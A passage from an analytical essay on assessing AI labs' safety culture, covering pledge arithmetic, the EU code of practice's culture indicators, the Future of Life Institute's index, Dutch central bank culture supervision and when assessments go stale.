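| Delays, when half of labs have a commercial reason | 65% | 55% | 1.18 | 54% | 23% |

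Real pledges are common too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 16 companies agreed in May 2024 to publish safety policies and that four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, and eight of the policies included conditions for halting a model's development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by summer 2026 four of those eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Because all four retreated, the retreat doesn't help an assessor tell them apart.

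An assessor learns more about a lab when it refuses to make a common pledge than when it makes one. If 5 percent of careful labs and 10 percent of careless ones refuse, a refusal halves the odds that a lab is careful, which lowers a 50 percent chance to 33 percent.

Assessors can also mistakenly count the same evidence several times. Ten independent pledges with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 each would multiply the odds by about 1.8. But a lab that signs one pledge will probably sign the rest, so all ten may be worth little more than one.

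Publicity can also mislead assessors. If careless labs announce every delay but careful labs announce only half of theirs, the public will hear about delays from 15 percent of careful labs and 10 percent of careless ones, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3.

This arithmetic doesn't separate culture from structure, since a lab may be careful because it fears a regulator. To learn about culture, an assessor should look for sacrifices that no law or contract required and that the lab was unlikely to be rewarded for.

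### How existing schemes treat culture

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly includes culture. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed it, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't listed as a signatory.

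In that chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". The chapter gives seven examples of indicators:

- leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff
- people can challenge decisions about risk
- incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the staff who assess risk have enough independence
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so
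- people use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year
- the company doesn't retaliate against people who give information about serious risks to the authorities

The incentives and the whistleblower policy are part of a company's structure, while the survey measures safety climate. Whether people use the reporting channels depends on both culture and structure. A company could therefore improve several of these indicators without changing what its employees expect of each other.

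The chapter is more specific about structure than about culture. It describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough, in which, for instance, the executive who monitors risk can't also run research or product development. It gives only examples for culture, and no figure for how many employees should feel comfortable raising concerns. But companies have to record their key decisions about risk and show these records to the EU's AI Office if it asks. This could be the code's most useful provision for judging culture, since the records aren't influenced by hindsight.

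The Future of Life Institute grades AI labs on 37 indicators in six areas, and only one indicator is mainly about culture. It covers whether employees feel able to report safety concerns, based on leaders' behavior, outside evidence and past incidents. Another includes "safety-oriented culture" among several aspects of risk governance. The reviewers chose their own weights, but if they had weighted the indicators within each area equally, the one on reporting culture would have made up about 4 percent of the overall grade.

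The institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can document. It also can't verify what companies tell it, and four of the nine didn't answer its latest survey. The grades are therefore better evidence of what labs disclose and promise than of how their staff behave. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3 and Mistral last with 0.33, but their cultures could differ by more or less than those scores suggest.

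De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, examines culture much more closely. VoxEU describes it as the first supervisor in the world to treat culture and behavior as sources of risk. DNB started after the 2008 financial crisis convinced it that supervising banks by facts and figures alone "no longer sufficed", according to its *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*. Finsia, an association for finance professionals in Australia and New Zealand, reports that a team of 13 experts carried out about 100 assessments in eight years. If the team was always that size, each assessment took at most about a year of one expert's time.

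DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) reviews examinations of 19 banks. The examiners look at how a group, usually the board, makes decisions, leads and communicates. They then look for explanations in how its members treat each other and what they believe. Two banks had the same visible problems, including slow decisions and hostile factions among the directors. The directors at one disagreed about how much weight to give the business side relative to risk control, while those at the other disagreed about whether to promote loyal insiders or hire newcomers. A survey might have given both banks the same score, although they needed different remedies.

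About half of the 19 banks overrated their own risk culture. Senior managers at one thought they were "invincible" at managing risk, so they saw little need to look for improvements. An AI lab's praise for its own safety culture is therefore weak evidence. But the central bank mostly examined banks it was already worried about, so overconfidence may be less common elsewhere.

The examiners found progress at banks they visited more than once, though some old habits persisted. The review had no comparison group, so it can't show that the supervision caused the progress or made any bank safer. DNB also cautions that it can compare banks only to a limited extent, and that detailed questions from a supervisor may encourage quick fixes, one of the habits it wants banks to give up. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at DNB, says he is careful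 not to focus too much on culture, because "governance affects behaviors".

The Dutch method would be hard to apply to AI labs because it depends on a supervisor's access to board members. It also works best when people are candid, and they will be less candid if their answers affect a public grade. An assessor with similar access to a lab would probably do better to use its findings about culture to choose which records and decisions to check next.

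### When an assessment expires

An assessment of a lab's culture needs a date because it describes the people who worked there at the time and the pressures they faced. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index on June 3, 2026. Since then, OpenAI has canceled a model and dismissed three safety researchers, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public and delayed training its next model. Rankings can also change quickly. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

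Old evidence should count for less because the lab may have changed since. Suppose a costly delay had raised an assessor's estimate of the chance that a lab was careful from 50 percent to 75 percent. If there is now a 40 percent chance that the lab has changed so much that the delay is no longer relevant, the estimate should fall to 65 percent (60 percent of 75, plus 40 percent of 50).

Under the EU code, companies reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market. They have to do it sooner if they have reason to think the framework, or their adherence to it, has become materially weaker. The European Commission's examples include a serious incident, a near miss or a major change in how a company develops its models. They don't include a stock market listing, a new chief executive or rapid hiring, although any of these could change a lab's culture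 before an incident occurs.

If a lab lists its shares, an assessor should look again at pay and ownership. Employees who can sell their shares may find it easier to leave or object, but they may also worry more about the share price. After a change of leader, an assessor should check whether the understandings staff relied on still hold, because at the Stanford technology firms a new chief executive mattered less than a change in the firm's model. The new leader's response to the first unwelcome test result would be especially informative.

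Rapid hiring can make an old survey nearly useless. If a lab doubles its staff in a year while 10 percent of its original employees leave, only 45 percent of the staff at the end of the year were there at the start. An assessor should survey the newcomers separately and ask what they think would happen if they tried to delay a launch. If their answers differ sharply from those of longer-serving staff, the lab hasn't passed on its old habits.

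An assessor should also reassess the lab if, for example, several safety staff leave at once, the lab weakens a pledge, or it makes a large financial commitment that it can meet only by growing quickly.
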